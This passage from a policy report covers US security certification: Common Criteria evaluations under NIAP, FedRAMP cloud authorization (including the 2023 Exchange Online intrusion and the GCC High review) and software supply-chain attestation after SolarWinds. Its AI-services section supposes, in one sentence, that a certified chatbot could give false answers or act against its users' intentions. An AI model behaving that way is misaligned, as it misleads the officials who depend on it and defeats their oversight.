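The laboratory then writes a detailed, confidential report. NIAP assigns reviewers, called validators, who follow the evaluation and decide whether its findings are sound. If they agree with the laboratory, NIAP issues the certificate, adds the product to a public list, and publishes the security target with a short validation report.

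### The 2002 rule

A federal policy, NSTISSP No. 11, gave vendors a reason to go through Common Criteria evaluation. It covers national security systems, which hold classified information or support intelligence, military command or weapons. From 1 July 2002, agencies could buy a commercial security product for these systems only if it had a Common Criteria certificate or had passed NIST's separate tests for cryptographic products. The rule also applied to products that provide security as a secondary function, such as operating systems.

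An agency could defer compliance, case by case, when the evaluated products did not cover everything its users might need or did not include the most current technology. This exception was potentially broad, because vendors often release a new version while the laboratory is still evaluating the old one. Products that agencies acquired before July 2002 were exempt.

The number of evaluated products still rose quickly. NIAP's list had about 20 products in January 2002 and 127 in February 2006, with another 142 in evaluation. By comparison, the Orange Book centre had completed 76 evaluations in fifteen years. Ten agencies told GAO they had also used the scheme when buying for other systems, where it was optional.

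### GAO's review

GAO studied the scheme between May 2005 and February 2006. It interviewed vendors, laboratories, officials and two industry groups, and sent a questionnaire to 24 major federal agencies. All 24 replied, and 18 had bought evaluated products. GAO did not verify the answers, although it reviewed supporting documents from the agencies.

Laboratories provided sample costs and times for EAL2 to EAL4, the levels most relevant to commercial products. GAO charted them on scales that end at $350,000 and 25 months, so no evaluation in the sample cost more or took longer. Vendors saw the process as longer than laboratories did because they counted from the day they decided to seek a certificate to the day they received it, while laboratories counted from signing the contract to the end of testing. Vendors also had to pay for preparing the documents. Shapiro wrote that Microsoft spent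 millions of dollars on documentation for Windows 2000, but gave no source for the figure.

Fifteen of the 18 agencies that bought evaluated products reported some benefit. Eleven of them found the list helpful in deciding what to buy, and nine valued the product documentation. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited thought evaluation had improved the way they developed products.

But 10 of the 18 agencies had difficulty acquiring evaluated products. All 10 complained that the products on the list were not the most current versions, so a buyer who followed the rule could end up with older software. Seven also could not find the products they needed.

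NIAP officials told GAO that evaluators found flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory had found errors in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated. Two or three fixes are few for a product as large as an operating system, and by Anderson's calculation about rare bugs, they might hardly reduce the chance that an attacker finds another flaw. A vendor could also respond to a flaw by removing the affected feature from the evaluation, so customers could receive a certified product that still contained the flaw.

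GAO concluded that nobody had measured whether the scheme worked. The laboratories knew what they had found and what vendors had fixed, but they had signed nondisclosure agreements with the vendors, and NIAP had not collected the information. GAO suggested publishing summary figures that would not identify any product. The Defense Department agreed and replied that NIAP had begun gathering data through monthly status reports. It described the goal as demonstrating that evaluations provide value, which differs slightly from testing whether they do.

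GAO also warned that extending the rule to all federal systems could worsen a shortage of validators. NIAP had lost about ten validators in fiscal year 2005, and new ones needed 12 to 24 months of training. Five to seven products were entering evaluation each month. Paying private laboratories had increased testing capacity, but government review was still a bottleneck.

### Windows 2000 at EAL4

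Microsoft announced in October 2002 that Windows 2000 had earned an EAL4 certificate, and promoted the certificate heavily, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). The evaluation used the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which the NSA had derived from the Orange Book's class C2.

Microsoft's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) covers Windows with one specific service pack and one patch, running on eight Compaq and Dell computer models. It excludes e-mail services, web applications and the firewall. The resulting certificate covered networked computers, unlike Windows NT's C2 rating as it stood in 1996. But the security target assumes that every other computer on the network is under the same management and follows the same security policy. It also assumes that users cooperate in a "benign environment" and that administrators are neither careless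 nor hostile.

Shapiro, who researched secure operating systems at Johns Hopkins University, thought these conditions made the certificate nearly worthless. The profile covered protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system security" and expressly excluded determined, well-funded attackers. Shapiro took this to mean that customers should not connect the computer to the internet, use e-mail on it, or install software from anyone they did not trust completely.

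He also criticized the assurance level, comparing EAL4 to an audit in which the accountant checks that all the paperwork is there but never checks the numbers. He wrote that evaluators inspected essentially none of the code. In his view, Microsoft had produced fairly strong evidence that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements. He conceded that no better operating system profile was available at the time, and that commercial Unix systems and Linux were no better than Windows.

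A blog post, *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), corrects Shapiro's account of how evaluators treat the code. At EAL4 they must examine a sample of it, and they are meant to keep sampling if they find cause for concern. They also visit the developer to check that it follows its documented processes. The official record suggests that the Windows 2000 evaluation involved a fair amount of work. According to NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), evaluators ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations and wrote their own tests for areas they thought it had missed.

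Shapiro therefore seems to have exaggerated the weakness of EAL4, but his point about the assumed threat stands. The blogger agrees that the profile was not enough for a computer on the internet, but replies that nobody had said it was. On this view, buyers should read the security target instead of comparing products by level. But the Windows 2000 target runs to about 100 pages of specialist language, and Patel observes that buyers rarely open such documents.

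NIAP's validators wrote that users might try to bypass the security controls, whereas Microsoft's security target assumes that users would cooperate.

### Who pays the evaluator

Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a contractor, helped set the requirements for the Windows 2000 evaluation by preparing the security target for Microsoft. SAIC was also the laboratory that evaluated Windows against that target, though different staff may have done the two jobs. Under the scheme, the vendor pays the laboratory's fee.

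SAIC also took Microsoft's side in two disputes over what the protection profile required. The profile listed two ways for administrators to select security events from the audit log: filtering them before the system records them and searching the records afterwards. Windows offered only the search. NIAP decided that the profile was meant to require only one of the two, and that it listed both because the standard format had no way to write "or".

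The profile also required the product to test that the hardware underneath it worked correctly. Microsoft and SAIC argued that their evaluation included the hardware, so there was nothing underneath to test. NIAP agreed after what its validators called "considerable discussion". Both decisions are defensible, but each relaxed a requirement, whereas official interpretations of the Orange Book had nearly always added requirements.

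A vendor can first influence an evaluation through its scope, by leaving out a weak component or assuming that something else on the customer's network will provide the protection. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a network camera with a Norwegian certificate. The certification report states that attackers have "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to the camera's local network, so the evaluators probably never tested its network connection. Even an honest laboratory cannot correct this, because its job is to check the claims in the security target.

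A laboratory has the most discretion when it looks for unknown weaknesses. The official method prescribes most feature tests step by step, but nobody can write such instructions for finding an unforeseen flaw. Patel argues that the depth of this search depends on the evaluators' skill, curiosity and remaining time, and that commercial pressure affects it because the vendor chooses the laboratory. Patel cites a case in which researchers defeated a certified PIN entry device for cards with little more than a paperclip, which they attached to the wiring through a hole they had made in the casing.

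Defenders of the scheme can point to oversight of the laboratories by both NIST and NIAP. NIST's accreditation programme reviews each laboratory every year. NIAP supervises each new laboratory's first evaluation, and its validators review every evaluation. For Windows 2000, the validators attended team meetings, read the test plans and examined selected evidence.

These checks should exclude incompetent laboratories and catch evaluators who skip required steps. But GAO cautioned that accreditation is a finding of competence and does not guarantee a laboratory's results. A validator who sees a report with few weaknesses cannot easily tell whether the product was sound or the evaluator didn't search thoroughly. The laboratory still has little commercial reason to spend an extra week looking for weaknesses.

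Janovsky and colleagues consider the conflict of interest serious enough to undermine the credibility of certification, and say it was one reason NIST moved away from relying on independent laboratories. This does not prove that vendor-paid laboratories pass products that a government evaluator would have failed. Nobody seems to have compared the two on the same products, and doing so would be difficult because laboratory reports are confidential.

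### Flaws in certified products

In 2017 researchers disclosed a flaw called ROCA in a software library that the chipmaker Infineon supplied with its security chips. The library generated encryption keys with a hidden pattern, which could let an attacker work out someone's private key from the public one. The chips had certificates at high assurance levels, and Patel notes that evaluators had judged them resistant to highly capable attackers.

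Card makers often build on chips that are already certified, so a flaw in one chip can affect many products. Janovsky and colleagues wrote software that reads certification documents and traces these connections. It linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found another 119 that referred to those 16. Some of the 119 may be unaffected, because the software cannot determine why one document refers to another.

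Estonia's national identity cards, which citizens also use to vote online, contained vulnerable chips. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September 2017, shortly before municipal elections. An Austrian company had warned all EU members in June, but the warning named only two products from a firm that builds on Infineon's chips and did not mention Infineon. Estonia's cards used a different certified chip with the same library. An expert could have made the connection from the published certificates, but only by knowing to search for the library's version number.

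A product can also be insecure if its maker uses a certified component incorrectly. In 2019 researchers found that a certified smartcard, Athena IDProtect, leaked information about its keys through the time it took to sign data. The card used a certified cryptographic library with two sets of functions, one secure and one fast. According to the library's security target, the fast set had no protection against certain attacks. The card's developers had probably used the fast set by mistake.

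Such cases show that certified products can fail. To estimate how often, Janovsky and colleagues matched 1,631 current and 3,725 expired certificates against the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of known software flaws. They found at least one vulnerability for 362 certificates, or about 7%.

The true share is probably higher, because the database does not record every flaw and the software could match only 684 certificates to a product in it. The 362 are more than half of those 684, but that proportion is a poor guide to the rest, since products tend to enter the database because someone has reported a flaw in them. Incorrect matches, about one in ten, inflate the count, as do flaws in parts of a product that its vendor had left out of the evaluation.

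About 41% of the vulnerabilities were already public when the product received its certificate. Some vendors had probably installed a fix by then, but the published documents often do not make this clear. The kinds of flaws were similar to those in open-source software, with buffer overflows the most common.

The study offers some support for the assurance levels. Products with higher levels had about as many known vulnerabilities as the others (a rank correlation of −0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, which could easily be chance), but their vulnerabilities were less severe on average (−0.28). Janovsky and colleagues call the second correlation strong, though by the usual standards it is modest. They left out smartcards, whose makers seldom report flaws to the database.

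This correlation cannot show that evaluation made the products safer. Vendors may seek high levels mainly for small, simple products, or for products they had already built with care. The study also had no comparison group of uncertified products, so it cannot show whether certified products do better than the rest, which is what Edelman asked about privacy seals.

Its evidence on how vendors handle flaws after certification is less favorable. The scheme lets a vendor make minor changes to a product without a full new evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 of the public notices of such changes to products with known vulnerabilities. One vendor took three years to fix three flaws that were public before its product was certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and updated the instructions so customers would keep it off. Several argued that a flaw fell outside the evaluation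 and gave their reasons in a report the public cannot read.

### Narrower profiles and exact tests

NIAP responded to some of these weaknesses by limiting vendors' choices. According to a 2013 NIST bulletin, NIAP would accept a product for evaluation only if it conformed to a NIAP-approved protection profile. Each profile came with its own tests, which had to meet or exceed the requirements of EAL1.

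The American scheme has since replaced assurance levels with "exact conformance". A vendor must claim every mandatory requirement in the profile and can add only what the profile permits. Two certified firewalls have therefore faced the same core requirements and tests, which makes them easier to compare. This addresses Schaefer's worry that many slightly different certificates would confuse customers.

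In Patel's example of a test, a vendor's target lists twelve combinations of encryption methods that its device is supposed to accept. The evaluator offers them to the device one at a time and finds that it accepts only nine. In Patel's experience, such errors are rarely deliberate. Vendors often copy a target from an earlier product or write it from a specification sheet without checking the version they ship.

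Exact tests create new gaps in what evaluators can check. Evaluators can easily test how a device responds to incoming connections, because they control the computer at the other end. Connections the device starts are harder to test, and evaluators sometimes have to copy their tools onto the device. To see whether it shuts down safely when a component fails, they may need a special version from the vendor that differs slightly from the product customers buy. They also test requirements one by one, so they can miss a flaw that appears only when two features interact. A certificate gives equal weight to all the requirements, however thoroughly the laboratory tested each one.

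The search for vulnerabilities is also fairly shallow. Under the current profiles, evaluators look up publicly known flaws in the product and try to exploit them, as an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge would. This can catch an outdated component if the laboratory knows the component is there. It is much less likely to stop the well-equipped attackers who target national security systems.

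Operating systems went through the same change. NIAP first worked on a profile with Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, and version 3.9 of their *General-Purpose Operating System Protection Profile* had a separate 84-page part on carrying out evaluations. In August 2015 NIAP released version 4.0 in its own name as the *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2015) and labelled it a "significant revision".

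The new approach gives buyers stronger evidence about a shorter list of claims. The government also regains some of the control it gave up when vendors began to write their own requirements. But it must write and update a profile for each type of product, and a new type of product may have no profile to meet.

### The scheme in 2025 and 2026

Products must still be certified against NIAP's profiles before they can be sold for use in US national security systems. Patel estimates that certification takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is similar to GAO's estimate twenty years earlier.

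Two recent changes to NIAP's rules address old complaints. The testing laboratory atsec reports in *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality* that since February 2025 the profile has had to cover a product's core functionality, which NIAP defines as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". This should make it harder to certify a product's minor features while leaving out the one customers buy it for. *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*, also by atsec, describes a May 2025 policy that specifies which known vulnerabilities keep a product off the approved list. The policy also sets the search terms evaluators must use to look for them, so the search depends less on each laboratory's diligence.

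Europe has kept the assurance levels. Under the European Union's Common Criteria scheme, a Nokia network device received a certificate at a version of EAL3 in September 2026, according to atsec's *Common Criteria Certificates*. When NIAP certified Apple's macOS 26 in July, the certificate listed a protection profile but no assurance level. A 2022 revision officially added exact conformance to the standard, so the Common Criteria now include both approaches.

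The scheme still certifies one fixed version of a product in one configuration. When a vendor releases a security patch, a customer can either install it and run an uncertified version or keep the certified version with its known flaw. Vendors can ask to extend a certificate to a patched version, but Patel finds that approval takes far longer than attackers need to exploit a flaw.

Customers also end up running products outside the certified configuration. The setup instructions are often in a separate supplement that many administrators never read, and some settings may be lost after a restart. Other settings change later, when someone enables an old encryption method for one outdated computer and forgets to disable it. Customers get no warning that the certificate no longer applies. The mismatch is worse for continuously updated software, such as cloud services, because a laboratory may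 have no stable version to evaluate.

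## FedRAMP and the authorization of cloud services

A cloud service runs on its provider's computers, and the provider may change it every day. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) therefore checks how a provider runs its service and aims to keep checking for as long as agencies use it.

OMB created FedRAMP in December 2011, a year after it told agencies to move to the cloud where feasible. Until then, each agency vetted cloud services itself. According to ProPublica, an investigative news organization, agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal security requirements differently. The programme, which GSA runs, was meant to end the duplicate vetting.

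### The design of 2011

An official at each agency still has to sign an authorization to operate, which formally accepts the risk of using the service. FedRAMP standardizes the evidence the official uses to make that decision.

The requirements depend on how much harm a security failure could do. A service is low impact if the harm would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it could be severe or catastrophic, as with many police and health systems. Each level has a baseline, a list of security controls the provider must have in place. Moderate services accounted for 76% of the authorizations that large agencies were using in April 2023, according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024).

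The provider chooses and pays an outside assessor to test its controls, much as vendors choose and pay their evaluators under the Common Criteria, but FedRAMP must approve the firm. A government body then reviews the results. Originally this was either an agency sponsoring the provider or the Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA. Other agencies can then sign their own authorizations based on the same documents.

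Authorization also brings continuing duties, known as continuous monitoring. Providers must report incidents, undergo periodic reassessment, and keep a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. For most of the programme's history, providers also needed approval before making significant changes to their services.

### One provider's path

A small company that sells software to businesses over the internet and wants federal customers can start by paying an assessor for a readiness review. If FedRAMP accepts the result, the company can show potential sponsors that it is prepared. It then has to find an agency willing to sponsor it, which has no fixed timetable and may never happen.

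The company will probably have to rebuild part of its service. Two providers told GAO that they had to change how they encrypted data, because federal rules accept only certain tested encryption products. Four had to run functions such as vulnerability management twice, once for commercial customers and once for the government. The company also has to describe all its controls in a system security plan using FedRAMP's templates, so its existing security documents may be of little use.

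Next, the assessor writes a test plan, carries out the full assessment and reports the results. The company responds with a schedule for fixing the problems the assessor found. One provider put the cost of its assessor alone at about $367,000.

The sponsoring agency reads all this, asks questions, analyses the remaining risk and decides whether to sign. Most agencies estimated that sponsoring a service cost between $69,000 and $400,000, though a few estimates were as low as $12,000 and one was $706,000. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated about $380,000 for each of the 27 services it sponsored between 2020 and 2022, or more than $10 million in all.

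FedRAMP's staff then do a final review. In late 2024 this step alone took more than a year and sometimes close to two, according to FedRAMP's review of the 2025 fiscal year (FedRAMP, 2025). A new provider that managed to find a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years. Providers estimated their total costs at $300,000 to $3.7 million. One small business reported costs of $3 million for staff, contractors, its assessor and infrastructure.

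Even after authorization, a provider needed approval to make significant changes to its service. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, complained in 2023 that this approval took 4 to 12 months. Federal customers could therefore be using older software than everyone else, which was also the main complaint about the Common Criteria.

### Poor records of cost and use

These cost figures are rough. GAO sent questionnaires to six agencies and 13 providers, too few to represent the rest, and hardly any had kept records of actual spending. Only eight providers gave estimates, totalling $12.4 million, and four of them left out their own labour and contractors. Among the agencies, Homeland Security included annual reassessments after authorization, while the Labor Department had tracked no costs at all. Some of the spread in the estimates therefore reflects differences in what was counted.

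OMB could not tell how much agencies spent on sponsoring FedRAMP authorizations, because it had asked them for one combined figure for cloud security, even though reducing costs was one of its reasons for creating the programme. GAO recommended that agencies track authorization costs consistently, and has since marked the recommendation as implemented because OMB told agencies in July 2024 to report them. That instruction does not by itself provide usable data, and in January 2026 FedRAMP was asking for public comment on how to report assessment costs.

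The 24 largest agencies had 390 FedRAMP authorizations in place in June 2017, 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023, about 60% more than in 2019. Six agencies had at least 100 each and 13 had fewer than 50.

But agencies did not always follow the rule to use only authorized services. Nine of the 24, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP, told OMB that they were using unauthorized services in the last quarter of 2022. The Treasury and Veterans Affairs were not among the nine, though both told GAO that they had used such services. They explained that some met specific needs and that others were in use before FedRAMP existed. GAO had recommended in 2019 that OMB monitor compliance and hold agencies to account, but OMB had still not fully done so by January 2024.

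### Reuse and the sponsor problem

The best argument for this expense is that several agencies can share one review. In April 2023 the 1,478 authorizations covered about 300 services, so on average nearly five large agencies used each one. If each agency would otherwise have spent $69,000 to $400,000 on its own review, sharing one saved the other four a total of $276,000 to $1.6 million per service. The provider also avoided four more assessments. The real saving is smaller, since an agency that reuses an authorization still has to read the documents, and some agencies might have done only a cursory review.

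Reusing an authorization works only if the second agency trusts the first. The May 2026 draft rules in FedRAMP's *Agency use* (2026) forbid agencies from adding security requirements for a certified service unless the agency head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need.

The sponsoring agency pays for a review that benefits everyone else, so each agency has a sensible reason to leave sponsorship to others, and too few reviews were done as a result. Four of the providers in GAO's sample, two of them small businesses, had difficulty finding a sponsor. Agencies wanted to use their services but did not want to bear the cost of going first. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, observed in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used and relied entirely on other agencies' work.

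The need for an agency sponsor probably hurts competition, because the companies most likely to find one already sell to the government. The Joint Authorization Board offered little help to newcomers, since it chose providers partly by how widely agencies already used their services. The Air Force had faced a similar circular problem when it tried to require a B2 system. High fixed costs are an added disadvantage for small firms. A company that spends $3 million on authorization needs an additional $3 million in profit from federal sales to break even, whether it has one agency customer or twenty. GAO warned that these difficulties could deter providers from applying, but there is no way to count how many never applied because of them.

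By late 2024, FedRAMP had authorized only a little more than 350 services in 13 years. FedRAMP itself wrote that its requirements had in effect forced providers to build separate government versions that were more expensive and worse than the commercial ones. Nearly every service it authorized in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was one of these separate versions.

### The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion

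In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The accounts were on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. According to ProPublica, the hackers got into the government version, known as GCC, which FedRAMP had authorized.

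The most detailed account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of government and private experts that investigated major incidents, found that the hackers had a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge proof that a user had logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but had put off doing so. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made it work for business and government accounts too, giving the hackers access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. When the Board reported, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

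State Department staff, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. They noticed it on 15 June, and the next day a custom alert they had nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi" went off several times. The alert relied on a log of who had opened which mailbox, and Microsoft provided that log only to customers with a more expensive licence. An agency with the basic licence could have used the same authorized service and had no way to see this evidence. The Board recommended that cloud providers include such logs at no extra charge.

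The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, partly because Microsoft lacked security controls that other cloud providers had. Either FedRAMP's baseline did not require those controls, or the reviewers missed their absence, or the system that handled the key was outside what they examined. The Board recommended that the government update FedRAMP and create a process for special reviews of authorized services after serious incidents.

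The intrusion shows that when many agencies rely on one review, they are all exposed to whatever it missed. A single intrusion is not enough to determine whether authorized services are safer than others on average.

### How GCC High won its authorization

The review of GCC High, Microsoft's more secure government product, took much longer. ProPublica reconstructed that review in March 2026 from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of them anonymous.

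The Justice Department authorized Microsoft's GCC High for its own use in early 2020, and in April the product reached FedRAMP for final review. The reviewers wanted diagrams of how data moved through each service and where Microsoft encrypted it. Microsoft replied that this was too difficult, so the reviewers agreed to start with Exchange Online. Months later the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where data was encrypted and decrypted. Reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

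According to a former reviewer, two assessment firms that Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, told FedRAMP privately that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged such confidential comments because it knew assessors might not want to criticize a paying client in an official report. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams.

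In October 2023, after 480 hours and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended its review of the Microsoft product and told the company to start again. Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which reviewed only two of the product's many services. The team found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for and fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture."

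FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. The team explained in its summary that a refusal would affect agencies already using the product. FedRAMP's rules had let agencies adopt it during the review, and the Justice Department's approval had encouraged others to do so. Defense contractors had bought it too, and after almost five years, refusing would have been far more disruptive than in 2020.

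Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted. John Bergin, who handled the matter for the company, compared the requests to a "rock fetching exercise". He also argued that because FedRAMP approves the assessors, it should have raised any doubts about their findings with them. Orange Book vendors had similar complaints, and a published example of an acceptable diagram would have made this dispute easier to settle. However, FedRAMP did send Microsoft a template, and the second team reached much the same verdict after setting the diagrams aside.

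The case is damaging to the programme because FedRAMP approved the product while its own experts were saying they could not judge the product's security. Nobody has shown that hackers exploited the gaps the reviewers worried about.

### A statute, a memorandum and a new process

Congress put FedRAMP into law in December 2022 with the FedRAMP Authorization Act. The act replaced the Joint Authorization Board with the FedRAMP Board and directed GSA to automate security assessments. It also requires annual reports to Congress on how long authorizations take and how many are issued and denied.

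In July 2024, OMB replaced FedRAMP's founding policy with memorandum M-24-15, which called for many more authorized services, more automation, and letting providers make changes without asking permission each time. According to ProPublica, the memorandum also required FedRAMP to be capable of rigorous reviews of providers' systems and encryption. GSA now describes a more modest role. It told ProPublica that FedRAMP's job is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. Many agencies lack the staff to make that decision well.

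In March 2025 GSA announced a new process, FedRAMP 20x. The older one, now called Rev5, relies on long written descriptions of each control. Under 20x, providers demonstrate their security through "Key Security Indicators", measurable results that software can check. For example, a provider might run a program that examines every database and reports any that are unencrypted, instead of writing a paragraph about how it encrypts stored data. A provider can repeat such a check daily, which suits a changing service better than an annual assessment. But the check will only find problems that someone thought to measure. An indicator for the age of signing keys might have flagged Microsoft's 2016 key, but only if the check covered the system that held it.

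The new process also does without sponsors, since FedRAMP certifies all 20x services directly, as the assessment firm Schellman explains. This removes the free-rider problem but gives a small office more work. ProPublica reports that, after cuts by the Trump administration, FedRAMP has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. In the first pilot, in 2025, FedRAMP finished reviewing only 13 of 26 complete applications, partly because of a government shutdown, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*. A second pilot, for moderate-impact services, had produced eight authorizations from 14 applications by March 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Timeline*.

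FedRAMP opened 20x to all providers in the summer of 2026 and replaced the three impact levels with four classes. The table takes its descriptions from *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* (Bennet, 2026) and its counts, as of the start of November, from *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026).

| Class | Closest old level | Typical use | 20x certifications |
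|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Entry level | 7 |
| B | Low | Small-scale services that essential work does not depend on | 12 from the pilots |
| C | Moderate | Common business services, including agency-wide ones | 1, plus about 14 from the pilots |
| D | High | The most sensitive systems | None |

Nearly 100 more services had started the process. Perplexity, an AI search company, received the first full Class C certification about two months after FedRAMP began accepting applications for that class, though the company could have begun preparing earlier.

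Rev5 will close to new applicants on 11 June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). FedRAMP plans to end existing Rev5 authorizations by the end of 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*. Providers must now send quarterly reports and notify customers of significant changes. FedRAMP also tests every quarter whether providers respond to its urgent messages, and a provider that does not respond can lose its certification.

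### Why authorizations got faster

FedRAMP completed 144 authorizations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, compared with about 350 in its first 13 years. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that authorization times had fallen from an average of over a year to about five weeks, and credited much of the drop to 20x.

That credit seems misplaced, since 131 of the 144 authorizations came through the old process and only 13 through 20x. The improvement came mainly from FedRAMP moving nearly all its staff onto the backlog. The FedRAMP Board had also changed the purpose of the final review from eliminating all risk to checking whether agencies have the information they need. This narrower review takes less time, so part of the improvement came from less checking, though providers benefit either way.

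The five weeks also cover only FedRAMP's own review, as FedRAMP (2025) explained in a July update. They exclude the time a provider spends preparing, being assessed and, under Rev5, looking for a sponsor.

Former staff told ProPublica that the programme had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that it had strengthened oversight. Figures on denials or on breaches of newly authorized services would help settle the question. Public data on uptake have become poorer. FedRAMP counted 350 new cases of reuse in fiscal year 2025, but in July 2026 it stopped showing reuse figures on its public list of services. In November it wrote that agencies were using the pilot services widely, but conceded that it lacked the data to show it.

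### AI services

FedRAMP has given some AI services priority since August 2025. To qualify, a service must be a conversational tool for routine use by federal workers (FedRAMP, 2025). At least five large agencies must want it, or the council of federal chief information officers must recommend it. The service must also be available through GSA's government-wide contracts and ready to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

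OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the list. By November 2026, ChatGPT had a Class C certification from the pilots, Google's Gemini for Government had a Class B certification, and Anthropic had begun the process.

The remaining criteria concern the service around the model. The service must support single sign-on, so that staff log in with their agency accounts, and let administrators give different users different permissions. It must keep each customer's data separate, and anything a model learns from training on an agency's data must stay in that agency's environment unless the agency agrees otherwise. These requirements are sensible for a tool into which officials will paste government documents, and they resemble what an agency would ask of any email or file-sharing service.

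None of the criteria covers the model's behaviour. A chatbot could meet all of them and run on perfectly protected servers, yet still give false answers or act against its users' intentions. An agency that wants evidence of how the model behaves has to ask for it separately, for instance through GSA's AI clause.

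## Secure software attestation, 2021 to 2026

The Common Criteria mandate and FedRAMP don't cover most of the software that civilian agencies run on their own computers. In September 2022 OMB introduced a requirement that applied to nearly all software and was much cheaper to meet. An agency could use a product only if the supplier had attested to following certain development practices. OMB dropped the requirement in January 2026.

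### The SolarWinds compromise

In December 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had put a back door into Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian intelligence. The hackers had broken into the company's build system, the computers that turn source code into a finished program, where their malware added the back door. SolarWinds then signed the program and sent it out as an ordinary update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the hackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

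The usual product checks would not have helped much. The digital signature was genuine, and the back door was not in the source code that SolarWinds's developers worked on. A laboratory might have found the back door by reverse-engineering the finished program, but a Common Criteria laboratory would probably have been examining an older version.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 five months later. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (Federal Register, 2023) lists the SolarWinds incident and the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier, among the incidents behind the order. The order, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2021), criticizes commercial software for lacking "adequate controls to prevent tampering by malicious actors". Many of the practices it lists therefore protect the systems a company uses to build its software, for example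 by keeping them separate and monitoring them for intruders.

The number of suppliers was another reason to assess practices rather than products. The government later estimated that 16,688 suppliers would have to attest. At the pace of American Common Criteria evaluations in 2006, evaluating one product from each supplier would take 200 to 280 years. The order did include product testing, but suppliers would do it themselves, following minimum standards from NIST.

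NIST set out the practices in its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) and published version 1.1 in February 2022. Its four groups of practices cover preparing the organization, protecting the software from tampering, producing software with few vulnerabilities, and responding to the vulnerabilities that remain. The framework describes results more than methods. For example, a company must securely archive the files and supporting data for each release, but can choose how. This lets small and large firms use the same framework, but makes compliance harder to judge.

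### Three years to a deadline

OMB made the framework a requirement with memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022). The memorandum covered operating systems, applications, cloud services, firmware and products that contain software. Agencies had until June 2023 to collect attestations for critical software, such as programs with special privileges on a computer, and until September 2023 for the rest.

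Agencies needed a standard form, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, was supposed to have ready for clearance by January 2023. CISA published its first draft in April. On 9 June, two days before the first deadline, OMB postponed both deadlines in memorandum M-23-16, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (2023). Agencies now had three months from the form's approval to collect attestations for critical software and six months for other software. Approval came in March 2024, so the final deadline was 8 September 2024, more than three years after the executive order.

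The second memorandum also narrowed the requirement. It exempted free commercial products such as web browsers, because agencies cannot negotiate with their makers. Software that a contractor wrote for an agency could count as the agency's own, and so be exempt, if the agency could ensure secure practices from design through maintenance.

Both memoranda bound only agencies. Under the executive order, a FAR clause was to follow, and agencies would then remove noncompliant products from the government's main purchasing contracts. *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that attestation would remain an internal agency rule until the FAR Council acted. The Council opened a case in 2023 but had not proposed a clause when OMB ended the requirement, so the government never carried out its strongest threat, which was to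 remove products from those contracts.

### What suppliers signed

CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) contains the final attestation form, known as the Common Form. The chief executive must sign it or delegate signing to an employee with authority to bind the company. A draft had allowed only the chief executive or chief operating officer to sign.

The signer attests that, "to the best of my knowledge", the company "presently makes consistent use" of four sets of practices. The table summarizes them and the wording that limits each commitment.

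| Subject | What the supplier states | Limiting words |
|---|---|---|
| Secure environments | It separates and protects the systems on which it develops and builds software, audits access to them, enforces multi-factor authentication, encrypts sensitive data and watches for intruders | Encryption "to the extent practicable and based on risk" |
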